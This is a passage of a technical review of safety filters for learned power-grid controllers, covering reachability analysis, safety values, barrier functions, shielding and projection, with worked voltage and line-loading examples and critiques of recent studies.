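### Mistakes that a later stage cannot correct

Suppose a controller generates 10,000 candidate actions, of which 100 would pass every check. The DC stage keeps 80 of those 100, along with 300 harmful actions. The AC stage examines all 380 and can reject the 300 harmful ones. The other 20 good actions are lost, because the 9,620 actions that the DC stage discarded are never checked again.

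The AC stage checks only the shortlist, so its results would show that 79% of the shortlisted actions were bad, but not how many good actions the DC stage had rejected. ToOp's 16.9% pass rate likewise covers only the candidates that reached AC validation. To estimate that number, engineers would have to run the AC check on a random sample of the actions the DC stage rejected.

A fast first stage should therefore be lenient. If DC loadings can be 10% too high, a cut-off at 100% will discard some actions whose true loading is 91%. A cut-off at 110% keeps them but requires more AC checks. The final check should instead require some margin below the limit, because the actions it accepts are sent to the breakers.

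Even a lenient first stage can miss good combinations of actions if it tests each action alone and drops the harmful ones. On ToOp's larger grid, no single split or disconnection passed validation, but some combinations removed almost all of the overload. Westerbeck and colleagues explain that two actions can help together even if each makes matters worse alone.

A false rejection does more harm when there are fewer alternatives. Several different topologies brought the larger grid down to 160 MW, so rejecting one of them would have mattered little. If only one action can stop a cascade, rejecting it can lead to a blackout.

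A later stage can correct a false acceptance only if it models what the earlier stage missed. AC validation can find a voltage violation that the DC stage could not represent. But an action that leaves generators likely to fall out of step can pass both stages, and with ToOp, the planners then have to notice the problem. If a learned controller operates breakers without a planner's review, its designers would have to convert the stability studies into limits that the AC stage can check, or restrict the controller to actions that engineers have already studied.

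## Reachability: checking what can follow an action

A power flow gives the state of the grid just after an action, with or without one further failure. It doesn't show whether the controller can still keep the grid within its limits ten minutes later. *Probabilistic Reachability Analysis of Multi-scale Voltage Dynamics Using Reinforcement Learning* (Hashima, Hoshino and colleagues, 2026) simulates a small grid in which a routine corrective action ends in collapse. A circuit trips on the line that brings in most of the power, and voltage drops at the load. The transformer feeding the load adjusts in steps to restore the voltage, and each step makes a nearby generator supply more reactive power. After about 80 seconds the generator reaches a protective limit and its internal voltage starts to fall. The grid collapses three and a half minutes later.

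Reachability analysis computes which states a system can reach and from which states it can still avoid a breach. A screen can use this analysis to reject an action that looks harmless now but would leave the controller unable to avoid a breach later.

### Forward, backward and safe sets

Let s be the system's state, a the controller's action and d the disturbance, which is everything affecting the system that the controller doesn't choose, such as changes in demand or wind. The next state is f(s, a, d). The forward reachable set after one step contains f(s, a, d) for every action the controller may take and every disturbance within the modelled bounds. Applying f again to each of those states gives the set after two steps, and so on.

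If the controller follows a fixed rule, the forward set contains every state the system could reach under that rule, and the system is safe for as long as no state in the set breaches a limit. If the actions are left open, the set also contains the results of bad actions, so a breach in the set doesn't mean the system is in danger, since a controller that makes better choices might avoid it.

Engineers find dangerous states by working backwards from a breach of the system's limits. *CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) defines the backward reachable set as the states from which the system will eventually fail whatever the controller does. When the model includes disturbances, the set also contains states from which a bad enough disturbance could force a failure. All other states form the safe set. From each of them, some way of choosing actions keeps the system within every limit, whatever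 modelled disturbances occur. A screen based on the safe set accepts an action only if every state that could result from it lies in that set.

### A voltage limit and a slow reactor

Suppose, with invented numbers, that voltage must stay at or below 435 kV and that disturbances can raise it by 0 to 1.5 kV a minute. Operators can connect a reactor that lowers it by 6 kV, but the reactor takes 3 minutes to connect. Disturbances can add up to 4.5 kV in that time, so operators have to order the reactor while the voltage is no higher than 430.5 kV. The safe set is therefore 430.5 kV or less.

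Now a controller proposes to reconnect a line, which would raise the voltage from 426 to 432 kV. The table gives the highest voltage that could follow if operators order a reactor at the same moment.

| Time | Without the action | With the action |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 426 kV | 432 kV |
| After 1 minute | 427.5 kV | 433.5 kV |
| After 2 minutes | 429 kV | 435 kV |
| After 3 minutes, just before the reactor connects | 430.5 kV | 436.5 kV |
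| After 3 minutes, just after it connects | 424.5 kV | 430.5 kV |

The action passes a check against the limit and a one-minute look-ahead, but the voltage can reach 436.5 kV before operators connect the reactor. The screen should reject the action for now and accept it three minutes later if the reactor is connected by then. The voltage is then at most 424.5 kV, and the action raises it to at most 430.5 kV.

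The state here must include pending reactor orders as well as voltage. If a reactor is due to connect in one minute, the grid is safe up to 433.5 kV. A reading of 433 kV can therefore be safe or unsafe, depending on what operators ordered two minutes earlier.

The 430.5 kV limit also assumes that operators have another reactor whenever they need one. If only one is left and the rise could last ten minutes, the highest safe voltage is 426 kV, because 426 + 15 − 6 = 435. The assumed speed of the rise matters even more. Six days before the 2025 blackout, voltage in south-western Spain rose by about 10 kV a minute. At that speed, no voltage above 405 kV would be safe with a three-minute wait.

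### The safety value

Engineers can calculate the safe set from a function V, the safety value. Leaving disturbances aside for a moment, it satisfies

V(s) = min{h(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a))}

where h(s) is the margin to the nearest limit, positive inside the limits and negative outside them. In the example it is 435 minus the voltage. A system with several kinds of limit needs a common scale, such as the percentage of each limit still unused.

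V(f(s, a)) is the safety value of the state that action a leads to, and maxₐ gives the highest such value over the possible actions. The outer min gives the smaller of that value and the current margin. V(s) is therefore the smallest margin the system will ever have if the controller acts as well as possible. If V(s) is zero or more, s is in the safe set. Good results at other times cannot make up for a breach, although they can in a sum of rewards.

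With disturbances the equation becomes

V(s) = min{h(s), maxₐ min_d V(f(s, a, d))}

The term min_d picks the worst disturbance for each action. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* that this order gives the disturbance an advantage, because the disturbance can depend on the action. The order is still sensible for a controller that must act before the coming weather is known, even though weather does not respond to switching.

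In the voltage example, with no reactor on its way and enough in reserve, V is 430.5 minus the voltage. It is 4.5 at 426 kV and −1.5 at 432 kV, which is the worst margin in the last column of the table.

Functions other than V can also satisfy the equation. For example, if no margin is ever below −100, a function equal to −100 everywhere satisfies it. To find V, a program starts with V = h and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. The first pass accounts for one step ahead, and the second accounts for two. Values never rise from one pass to the next, and when they stop changing, the program has found V.

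### When the system is already outside its limits

Corrective actions often start outside the safe set, where the guarantee that the system will stay within its limits doesn't apply. If the voltage is already 437 kV, h is −2, and V is −2 or lower whatever the controller does. The worst margin is −2 both for a plan that lowers the voltage to 430 kV in three minutes and for one that leaves it at 437 kV all day.

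Albustami, Taha and Johnson (2026), in *Power System CBFs*, encountered this on a standard test grid with 39 buses (nodes), where two of the ten generator buses start below the lower voltage limit. They left those two out of their voltage tests and described such cases as "recovery problems" outside the scope of their theory.

The reach-avoid formulation deals with recovery by using two sets of limits. The controller has to return the system to its normal range without crossing harder limits on the way. Let ℓ(s) be the margin inside the normal range, negative while the system is outside it, and let h(s) now be the margin to the harder limits. The recursion is

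V(s) = min{h(s), max{ℓ(s), maxₐ min_d V(f(s, a, d))}}

Under the inner max, the system succeeds if it is in the normal range now or if some action leads to a state from which it can still get there. The outer min requires the system to stay within the harder limits in the meantime. The program starts with V = min{h, ℓ}, and each pass allows one more step for the recovery, so stopping after a fixed number of passes sets a deadline. For a line with a 15-minute emergency rating, that rating is the harder limit, and the program makes 15 passes with one-minute steps.

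The target should be chosen carefully, because a system that reaches its normal range may not be able to stay there. Suppose the voltage is 437 kV, and power plants start to disconnect at the harder limit of 440 kV. Ordering a reactor and waiting for it is too slow, since the voltage could reach 441.5 kV. Opening a lightly loaded line immediately lowers the voltage by 3 kV, to 434 kV. A target of 435 kV would count this as a complete recovery, even though 434 kV is outside the safe set and disturbances can push the voltage back over 435 kV within a minute.

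The better target is the safe set for the normal limits, 430.5 kV or less. If operators connect reactors one at a time after opening the line, the voltage can peak at 438.5, then 437, then 435.5 kV, and is at most 429.5 kV after nine minutes. The plan needs three reactors to work. With two, the voltage could still be 431 kV at the end, so a screen should not count the recovery as assured.

### Tables of values

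Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, the oldest way to compute V, stores V in a table with one entry per state on a regular grid and repeats the recursion until the entries converge. It handles nonlinear systems and switching, and its accuracy depends mainly on the grid spacing. The voltage example needs about 400 entries, one for each combination of 100 voltages and four possible waiting times.

The table grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *Beyond Binary Controllability* (Albustami, Taha and Kazma, 2026) uses a nine-bus test grid whose generators and controls have 12 state variables. At 100 values per variable, a table for this grid would need 10²⁴ entries. Halving the spacing between values would multiply that number by 4,096.

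### Enclosing the reachable states

Set-based methods describe a whole reachable set with a formula. Many use a zonotope, the set of all points

c + ξ₁g₁ + ξ₂g₂ + …

where c is the centre, the vectors g₁, g₂ and so on are called generators (no relation to power stations), and each ξ can take any value from −1 to 1. Two generators give a parallelogram, and more give shapes with more sides.

Zonotopes suit linear systems, in which the next state is As + Ba + d for fixed matrices A and B. A program gets the next set by multiplying the centre and generators by A and then adding the generators for the possible actions and disturbances. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* (2026) gives the formulas. Suppose a meter reads 426 kV, accurate to within 0.5 kV, and the voltage rises by 0 to 1.5 kV a minute. Each minute then adds 0.75 to the centre and a new generator of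 0.75. After three minutes with no reactor, the centre is 428.25 and the generators are 0.5, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.75. The generators add up to 2.75, so the voltage is between 425.5 and 431 kV.

Each step adds generators, so programs merge some of them into a slightly larger shape to limit their number. For a nonlinear system, they also add a bound on the error of the linear approximation. The resulting enclosure contains every state the model can reach, along with some it cannot. If the enclosure stays within the limits, so does every reachable state. If it crosses a limit, the states beyond that limit may all be unreachable, so a screen that rejects the action may be rejecting a good one.

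*Reachability Analysis for Power Systems with Heterogeneous Resources via Jordan Transformation* (Ajeyemi, Colot and colleagues, 2026) makes the calculation fast by simplifying the grid model. *Power System CBFs* keeps the nonlinear equations and the voltages. *Beyond Binary Controllability* calculates how far a chosen recovery target lies from the nearest state that the controls can bring about in 10 seconds, without building the reachable set. Albustami, Taha and Kazma also ran CORA, a general-purpose reachability program, for comparison.

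| Method | Model | Test grid | Computing time | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | Linear | 9 buses; failed on 39 and 200 | 13 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Distance to one target | Linear | 200 buses | 2 to 18 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Ajeyemi and colleagues | Linear, fixed voltages | 39 buses | 0.1 seconds | Several seconds |
| *Power System CBFs* | Nonlinear, with voltages | 39 buses | 8 minutes | 2.5 seconds |

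CORA's sets for the nine-bus grid had up to 34,057 generators for 12 state variables, which helps explain why it failed on the larger grids.

The distance method can show quickly that a recovery plan won't work, at least in the linear model. It doesn't check whether the system stays within its limits along the way, so it covers only the "reach" half of reach-avoid. Albustami, Taha and Kazma also report that recovery targets move further out of reach as load and the share of renewables rise. But they tightened the limits on the controls in the same cases, so the tests don't separate the effect of the tighter limits from that of load and renewables.

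Ajeyemi and colleagues' method is fast because it uses DC power flow and leaves out the generators' voltage regulators. They compared its results with detailed simulations, which is a useful test of the simplified model. However, the guarantee covers only that model, which cannot predict an overvoltage.

The nonlinear calculation took about 190 times as long as the period it covered, so engineers could use it only in advance. It certified the frequency of the 39-bus grid and the voltage of a smaller grid with four generators, both during a gentle 2% rise in load. In harder tests, such as the loss of a generator on the smaller grid, the controls were too weak to keep every quantity within its limits, so no certificate was possible.

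Choosing the disturbances was also difficult. In *Power System CBFs*, Albustami and colleagues found that a bound based on the steepest part of the planned load rise would allow demand to grow about 4,000-fold in 1.5 seconds. No grid could survive that, so no action would pass. They instead assumed that loads would stay within 1% of the forecast, so the certificates hold only if the forecast is that accurate.

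### A house that can run alone for an hour

In *Contingency-constrained economic dispatch with safe reinforcement learning*, Eichelbeck, Markgraf and Althoff (2022) applied backward reachability to a learned controller for a house with solar panels, a grid connection and two batteries. The controller, which they trained with PPO, decides each minute how much energy to store, buy and sell to keep costs down. A cheap decision can have the side effect of leaving the house without enough charge if the grid connection fails. They therefore required that the batteries always be able to carry the house through an hour without the grid.

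The safe set for this requirement comes from working backwards through the hour in 60 one-minute steps. At the end of the hour, any permitted charge is acceptable, from 0.34 to 6.54 kWh in each battery. For each earlier minute,

Xₜ₋₁ = A⁻¹(Xₜ ⊕ (−B)U) ∩ X_lim

where Xₜ is the set of acceptable charges at minute t, U contains the battery powers that would meet the forecast demand, and X_lim contains the permitted charges. The symbol ⊕ means adding every member of one set to every member of the other. In words, the program finds every charge from which some battery power leads into the next minute's set, and then removes any charge outside the permitted range. The intersection of two zonotopes is not always a zonotope, so they used constrained zonotopes, which add linear equations for the ξ values.

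The result can limit how charge is split between the batteries, as well as setting a minimum total. Suppose the house needs 2 kW from its two batteries for the hour. With 98% efficiency and the minimum charges included, they must hold about 2.7 kWh between them, in almost any split. If the house needs 5 kW, they must hold about 5.8 kWh, and each needs at least 1.9 kWh because neither can deliver more than 3.5 kW.

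When the controller proposed an action that led outside the safe set, the software replaced it with the nearest action that stayed inside it. Over 50 simulated days, the charge never fell short by more than 0.0000001 kWh, which the researchers attribute to the solver's numerical tolerance. Another controller, which was only penalised for shortfalls during training, fell short by up to 0.67 kWh. The safe controller's running costs were about 7% higher than that controller's. The slowest check took 0.23 seconds, well within the one-minute step.

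This is strong evidence that the method works on a very small system. The model has two state variables and leaves out voltages, line losses and power flows. It also uses the lowest forecast of solar output minus demand, which guards against running out of charge but not against overfilling the batteries. A real house could reduce its solar output, but the model doesn't include that option.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) describes a related test for systems with random noise, in which every possible next state must be in the safe set.

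### Learned safety values

A neural network can replace the table of values when there are too many state variables. It learns from simulated steps, but the recursion needs a change first, because it has more than one solution. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, credit the usual remedy to work by Fisac and colleagues in 2019. Without disturbances, it is

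V(s) = (1 − γ)h(s) + γ min{h(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a))}

With γ below 1 there is only one solution, and training can converge on it. However, later breaches count for less, as later rewards do when rewards are discounted. In the voltage example with one-minute steps and the steepest rise, γ = 0.9 changes the value at 432 kV from −1.5 to −0.66. With γ = 0.8 the value is +0.07, so a screen would accept the harmful action. The solution gives the true safe set only as γ approaches 1.

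Even with a suitable γ, the network's values are estimates. Oh and colleagues trained a network for a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state variables, while a second network learned to choose the worst disturbances. In 50 trials against those disturbances, a filter that used the learned values to make gentle corrections to the robot's movements kept it safe every time. A filter that took over completely when it predicted danger kept it safe in only 38% of trials. Fifty successes in a row are encouraging, but a filter with a true failure rate of 5% would still have a 1 in 13 chance of achieving them. Rao and colleagues likewise report violations that are near zero but not zero.

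Tabbara and colleagues note that conformal prediction can turn measured errors into a probabilistic guarantee. Engineers compare the network's values with the true outcomes for a fresh sample of states, and add a margin large enough to cover, for example, 99% of the errors. The guarantee applies to new states from the same population. Corrective actions take place in unusual states, which are rare in a sample from ordinary operation, so the guarantee may not hold for them.

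In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) use a learned policy without having to trust it. A simple controller provably keeps the system within a small set of states, and they train a backup policy to steer the system into that set. To check a state, a program simulates the backup policy starting from that state. If the simulated path respects every limit and ends in the small set on time, the state is safe, because the system can follow that path. A poorly trained backup policy makes the program reject more safe actions but doesn't make the program accept unsafe ones.

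The tests covered systems with up to ten state variables, and the proof assumes an exact model without disturbances. In the voltage example, one simulation with the steepest possible rise would be enough, since a slower rise is never worse. On a real grid, no single disturbance is the worst for every limit, so a screen would have to simulate many disturbances or enclose them all in a set.

Hashima and colleagues estimate the probability that the grid keeps running for a chosen period, rather than computing a guaranteed safe set. Their training gives a reward of 1 if the grid is still running at the end of the period and 0 otherwise, so the expected reward equals that probability. The estimated risk of collapse rose with the generator's output and the length of the period, and fell when the controller could adjust the voltage that the transformer tries to restore. Operators could weigh this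 risk against the drawbacks of acting, but the method was tested on a grid with only four buses.

### Switching and large networks

Topology actions are awkward for set-based methods because every switching action changes the equations. The 14-substation contest grid has 203 distinct actions, so looking six steps ahead involves up to 203⁶ (about 70 trillion) sequences, each with its own reachable set. Merging the sets reduces computation but loses accuracy. If opening a line produces voltages of 424 to 426 kV and leaving it closed produces 430 to 432 kV, a single interval covering both runs from 424 to 432 kV and includes voltages that neither choice would produce.

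Relays and other automatic devices make reachable sets harder to compute because they act when the state crosses a threshold. If only part of a reachable set has crossed it, the program has to split the set and follow the parts separately. Methods for such systems exist, and *Review on Set-Theoretic Methods for Safety Verification and Control of Power System* (2020) lists a 2007 paper that used one to predict voltage instability. But *Power System CBFs* leaves out hard limiters and protection logic, and treats the loss of a generator as two smooth periods joined at a known moment. A screen for cascades can't assume that the moment is known, because it has to predict the order and timing of the trips.

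Size is a problem even without switching. The 39-bus model in *Power System CBFs* has about 170 variables that adjust instantly, such as voltages, and preparing its equations took minutes. The preparation did not finish in a practical time for a 140-bus grid with about 600 such variables, and transmission grids can have thousands of buses.

Engineers can divide a large network into areas and analyse each one separately, treating the effects of neighbouring areas as a disturbance with a fixed bound. They then have to show that each area will stay within the bounds assumed for it in its neighbours' analyses. This method makes the results more cautious. If a neighbouring area could add another 1 kV a minute in the voltage example, the highest safe voltage would fall from 430.5 to 427.5 kV, even if that area's operators would help by connecting reactors of their own.

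For corrective actions on a large grid, reachability is probably most useful for a few slow quantities, such as the remaining reactive reserve, the charge in batteries or the minutes left on an emergency rating. A model with three or four of these is small enough for a table of values, and ordinary power-flow calculations can check the individual lines and voltages. The bounds in the small model then have to cover everything it leaves out. In the voltage example, the bound of 1.5 kV a minute would have to include the effect of power plants disconnecting.

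## What happens after an action is rejected

When a screen rejects an action, the breakers and generators still need an instruction, even if it is only to stay as they are. A safety filter, or shield, combines a screen with a rule for choosing that instruction. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts automatic filters into masking, replacement and projection. A system can instead pass the decision to a person.

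| Response | Input | Rule | Output | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | The state and all available actions | Remove every action that fails the screen before the controller chooses | The controller's choice among the rest | Short lists of switching actions |
| Replacement | The state and one proposed action | If the action fails, use a fallback | The proposal or the fallback | Switching and continuous setpoints |
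| Projection | The state and one proposed setpoint | If the setpoint fails, find the nearest one that passes | The proposal or its nearest accepted neighbour | Continuous setpoints, such as generator output |
| Handover | The rejected action, its predicted violations and the time left | An operator decides before a deadline | The operator's action or a default | Problems that develop over minutes |

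### Masking and replacement

Suppose the controller in the three-path example opens L4 with probability 60%, moves 20 MW from A to C with probability 10%, moves 20 MW to B with probability 20%, and moves 110 MW to B with probability 10%. Under the "nothing worse" rule the first two actions fail. A mask sets their probabilities to zero and rescales the others:

π′(a) = π(a) / (sum of π over all accepted actions)

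The accepted actions had a total probability of 30%. With their probabilities rescaled to total 100%, the controller now moves 20 MW to B with probability 67% and 110 MW with probability 33%.

The filter has to check every action before each decision. That is practical for the 203 actions on the 14-substation contest grid, but not for the 168,596 rearrangements on the larger European grid in the ToOp tests. In a variant that needs less computation, the controller ranks its options and the filter carries out the highest-ranked one that passes.

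Masking works poorly for continuous setpoints. Krasowski and colleagues propose a method that scales the controller's full range down to the accepted range, but both ranges must have the same midpoint. If a controller can move 0 to 200 MW to B and only 110 MW or more is acceptable, no range centred on 100 MW fits, so the method can't produce an acceptable setpoint.

Replacing a rejected action requires checking only the proposed action and having a fallback that is known to be safe. The fallback can be an accepted action chosen at random or the output of a failsafe controller that engineers designed in advance. If there is no time to search for accepted actions, only the failsafe controller is practical.

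Krasowski and colleagues compared the three automatic responses on a simulated pendulum and a simulated drone, using five learning algorithms and ten training runs for each. All three prevented every violation. On the drone, replacement with a random safe action earned the highest average reward and intervened least. However, these systems always started in a state from which a safe action existed, while a grid that needs corrective action may have no safe action available.

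### Projection

Projection keeps as much of the controller's proposal as the screen allows. If û is the proposed setpoint, the filter solves

minimise ‖u − û‖² over u, subject to u passing the screen

where ‖u − û‖ is the distance between the two setpoints. Eichelbeck and colleagues used this method for their house with two batteries.

In the three-path example, let u_B and u_C be the megawatts moved from A to B and from A to C. L4 then carries 100 − u_B/3 + u_C/3 MW. Ignoring line failures, L4 stays within its 95 MW limit only if u_B − u_C is at least 15. If the controller proposes moving 20 MW to C, which would worsen the overload, the nearest accepted action moves 17.5 MW to B and 2.5 MW to C.

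L4 now carries exactly 95 MW, with no margin. Krasowski and colleagues found that this caused problems in practice, because small numerical errors could push an action outside the accepted set, and consecutive projections left fewer and fewer safe actions. They recommend projection mainly to engineers who already have a barrier function or a predictive controller, and suggest research on projecting to a point inside the accepted set, away from its boundary.

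There is no useful way to measure the distance between switching actions. Opening any one of the four lines changes one switch compared with doing nothing, so counting changed switches cannot identify the best substitute.

### Passing the decision to a person

In 2017, Donnot and colleagues planned to leave the choice to the dispatcher whenever their software found no acceptable action. This works if the grid can operate safely while the dispatcher decides. For example, if line L4 has a 15-minute rating that covers its present flow, and redispatch takes 10 minutes to arrange, the dispatcher has five minutes to decide. In the 2011 blackout, the Path 44 scheme acted within 23 seconds, so a request for human approval would have come too late.

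A handover to an operator therefore needs a deadline and a default action in case the operator doesn't answer in time. The filter should check that the grid can stay within its temporary limits until the deadline and that the default action will still work then. It should also screen the operator's choice, because people in a hurry make mistakes too, as E.ON Netz's dispatchers did in 2006.

### Control barrier functions

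Projection is fast if the safety condition takes a simple mathematical form. A control barrier function h(x) provides one for continuous controls. It is positive inside a safe set, zero on the edge and negative outside, and the filter allows only controls u that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x))

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes under control u, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Suppose h is a voltage margin in kilovolts and α(h) = 0.5h per minute. With 4 kV of margin, the voltage may rise by at most 2 kV a minute. With 1 kV it may rise by at most 0.5 kV a minute, and at the edge it may not rise at all. A system that starts in the safe set therefore stays there.

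Many engineering models have the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u. The inequality is then linear in u, so the filter can find the nearest accepted control by solving a quadratic programme, a standard problem that computers solve quickly.

The guarantee requires an accurate model, or a bound on its errors that the inequality takes into account. The filter also has to update the control often enough, and every state in the safe set must have some available control that satisfies the inequality. This last condition is the hardest to meet. The plain margin 435 kV − V does not meet it in the earlier voltage example, because operators must wait three minutes for a reactor and cannot stop the voltage rising until then. The same margin could work for a power-electronic converter that adjusts reactive power almost instantly, provided the converter has enough capacity.

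An overly cautious barrier can also make the controller perform its task badly. Yun and colleagues tested filters on a simulated drone that had to fly a loop without rising above a 3-metre ceiling. A standard barrier filter kept the drone below the ceiling in all 10,000 test flights, but the typical position error was 3.71 metres. The filter could correct only thrust, not rotation. Their own method, which derives the barrier from simulations of a backup policy, also kept the drone below the ceiling every time and reduced the typical error to 0.59 metres.

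The inequality applies to smooth changes. Opening a line makes the flows jump, so a filter that checks switching actions has to compare h before and after the action.

### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter accepts an action if it can find a plan that begins with that action and ends somewhere safe. Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard form for a linear system:

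minimise ‖û − u₀‖² over the planned controls u₀, u₁, …, u_N₋₁

subject to

- xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ at each step k
- every state and control within its limits
- x_N in a terminal safe set

The terminal safe set contains states from which a known controller can keep the system within its limits indefinitely. The filter carries out only u₀ and solves the problem again at the next step. If it finds no solution, it continues with the rest of the previous plan, as Krasowski and colleagues explain.

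In the voltage example, suppose the voltage is 422 kV and the controller proposes to reconnect a line, which would raise the voltage to 428 kV. The filter finds a plan that reconnects the line now and, one minute later, orders a reactor to connect. Even with the steepest modelled rise, the voltage peaks at 434 kV and falls to 428 kV when the reactor connects. The filter accepts the action and stores the plan. If its calculation fails a minute later, it orders the reactor to connect.

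If the model is exact and the terminal set is valid, a filter that finds a plan at the start always has one to follow. If there are disturbances, the plan must work for every disturbance within the assumed bounds.

Yin and colleagues tested a standard predictive filter in a case where these conditions do not hold. The filter used a linear approximation of the nonlinear motion of a simulated cart that balances a pole. They gave the filter increasingly bad proposals. In one test, the cart broke its limits in 68% of steps with the filter and 23% without it. With worse proposals, the solver found no solution.

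The solver failed in the same way on a simpler, linear system. Yin and colleagues attribute the failure to the filter's short horizon, which they say can let the system drift into states it cannot recover from. But a valid terminal set should prevent that, so the filter they tested probably did not meet the conditions for the guarantee.

The filter did much better on a simulated system of four water tanks. A crude control that ran the pumps at full input for the first half of the test broke the limits in 94% of steps, and the filter reduced this to zero. Yin and colleagues also trained a filter by reinforcement learning. It caused no violations in any test, including those where the standard filter failed.

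### A shield on a simulated grid

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (April 2026) tested replacing rejected actions on Grid2Op. Its shield simulates each proposed action one step ahead and vetoes it if any line would be overloaded. The study compared a plain PPO policy with a hierarchical one, which selects abstract switching goals and leaves the feasibility check to a lower layer. Episodes lasted at most 200 steps, or about 17 hours if each step is five minutes. In the stress test, a line was out of service from the start or failed during the episode.

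| Test and controller | Average steps | Average peak loading | Vetoes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| **14-bus grid, normal conditions, 30 episodes** | | | |
| Plain policy | 164.3 | 0.92 | Not applicable |
| Plain policy with shield | 187.6 | 0.89 | Not given |
| Random safe actions | 102.1 | 0.96 | Not given |
| **14-bus grid, forced line outages, 20 episodes** | | | |
| Plain policy | 50.35 | 1.21 | 0 |
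| Plain policy with shield | 158.0 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Hierarchical policy with shield | 200.0 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| **Larger grid, no retraining** | | | |
| Plain policy | 200.0 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Shield only | 200.0 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| Hierarchical policy | 200.0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Hierarchical policy with barrier-style filter | 200.0 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

Under forced outages, the shield more than tripled the plain policy's survival, from 50 steps to 158. The hierarchical policy with a shield had perfect survival, but its shield vetoed only about five decisions in 20 episodes, or one in 800, so the policy itself must account for most of its advantage over the plain policy. The study gives no stress-test result for the hierarchical policy without its shield, so the shield's contribution to its survival is unknown.

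The larger grid provides no evidence that shielding helps survival, because every controller lasted all 200 steps. Peak loading was almost the same under the plain policy as under the hierarchical policy with its filter. The description of this grid is also inconsistent, because it gives 59 lines in one passage and 118 buses in another, and connecting 118 buses takes at least 117 lines.

A comparison with doing nothing would have been useful. In Zetto and colleagues' tests on a grid with 14 substations, a controller that did nothing survived about 850 five-minute steps on average. If the scenarios are comparable, such a controller might have beaten the plain policy under normal conditions.

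### The claim of a hard guarantee

In the shielding study's stress test, the shielded plain policy had an average peak loading of 1.14, so lines were overloaded while the shield was active. This contradicts the study's claim that its architecture satisfies hard operating constraints however good or bad the policy is.

The main text describes a shield that looks for the nearest safe alternative, including redispatch. But according to the appendix, the controller could only do nothing or open one line, and the shield replaced every vetoed action with doing nothing. The shield vetoed actions with a predicted loading above 0.98, but it had no other fallback if doing nothing also led to an overload.

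In the three-path example, vetoing every harmful action leads to the cascade that the shield was supposed to prevent. L4 is at 105% of its limit. Opening L3 or L4 cuts the path through C and puts L2 at 107%. Opening L1 or L2 puts L4 at 158%. The shield correctly vetoes all four actions, so L4 stays overloaded. Under Grid2Op's usual rules, L4 trips after a few steps, which overloads L2. When L2 also trips, L1 has to carry all 300 MW, 188% of its limit.

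A policy that always chooses the same action in the same state can make this worse. While the state hardly changes, the policy keeps proposing the same action, and the shield keeps rejecting it until the line trips.

When no line is overloaded yet, the one-step look-ahead can also accept an action that keeps every line within its limits for five minutes but leaves no acceptable action afterwards. The study acknowledges that catching delayed overloads requires a longer prediction. Its check also does not simulate the loss of another line.

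Doing nothing is a safe fallback only if the grid can stay within its limits without intervention until the controller finds something better. The filter should check doing nothing like any other action. If no action passes, the filter needs a rule for choosing the least harmful one, such as the action with the highest safety value or the one that returns the grid to its safe set soonest. The available actions must also include some that can help. In the example, that means adding redispatch, because neither opening a line nor doing nothing can relieve L4 without overloading L2.

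### Learning with and without the filter

Training a policy without its filter does not teach it to avoid the actions that the filter will reject. The filter then has to intervene often, and the combined system may perform poorly even if it is safe. Researchers have seen such systems switch back and forth between the policy's action and the filter's correction, a problem known as chattering.

Training with the filter improves performance but can make the policy dependent on it. Yun and colleagues tested this on the drone with 1,000 flights per arrangement.

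| Filter in training | Filter in use | Flights below the ceiling | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 100% | About 0.91 m |
| Yes | Yes | 100% | 0.50 m |
| Yes | No | 0% | 0.84 m |

Once the researchers removed the filter, the policy that had trained with it flew the drone above the ceiling on every flight, by an average of 0.49 metres. The loop it was meant to follow reached 0.5 metres above the ceiling, so the policy had apparently learned to aim for the loop and let the filter keep the drone below the ceiling. The task encouraged this by rewarding the drone for following an unsafe path. A grid controller could learn to rely on a filter in the same way if its reward favours running lines close to their limits.

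It is acceptable for the policy to depend on the filter if the filter is always active. Operators should not treat a good record with the filter as evidence that the policy would perform well without it.

Training with a filter can also hide why an action failed. In the projection example, a proposal to move 20 MW to C becomes 17.5 MW to B and 2.5 MW to C. A proposal to move 10 MW each to B and C becomes the same action. The second proposal was much closer to being acceptable, but both get the same reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* calls this action aliasing. Moving from the first proposal towards the second doesn't increase the reward, so the learning algorithm may stop improving.

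The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes:

penalty = w‖û − u‖²

where û is the proposed action, u is the one carried out, and w is a weight that the designers choose. The squared distance is 612.5 for the first proposal and 112.5 for the second, so the algorithm can now tell which is better.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* tested this penalty on a pendulum, a drone, a navigation task and a home energy system. With a standard algorithm that samples actions from a learned distribution, the penalty helped a great deal on the first two tasks and slightly on the energy system. It slightly reduced performance in navigation, where the best route passes close to obstacles. The penalty discourages a policy from working near the edge of the accepted set, which may often be where a grid operates best. Krasowski and colleagues found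 that even a fixed penalty for each intervention helped on their pendulum and drone.

Another approach builds the filter into the policy and calculates how each change in the proposal affects the executed action. Aliasing remains, because some changes don't alter that action. In the same four-task study, several training runs with this approach failed to converge. With added penalties, it matched or beat the simpler approach but took 3 to 12 times as long to compute.

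### When filtering costs nothing in the long run

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that a filter need not reduce the performance a policy can eventually reach. Their theorem concerns a perfect filter. Let Ω be the largest safe set and s a state in it. A perfect filter φ satisfies two conditions:

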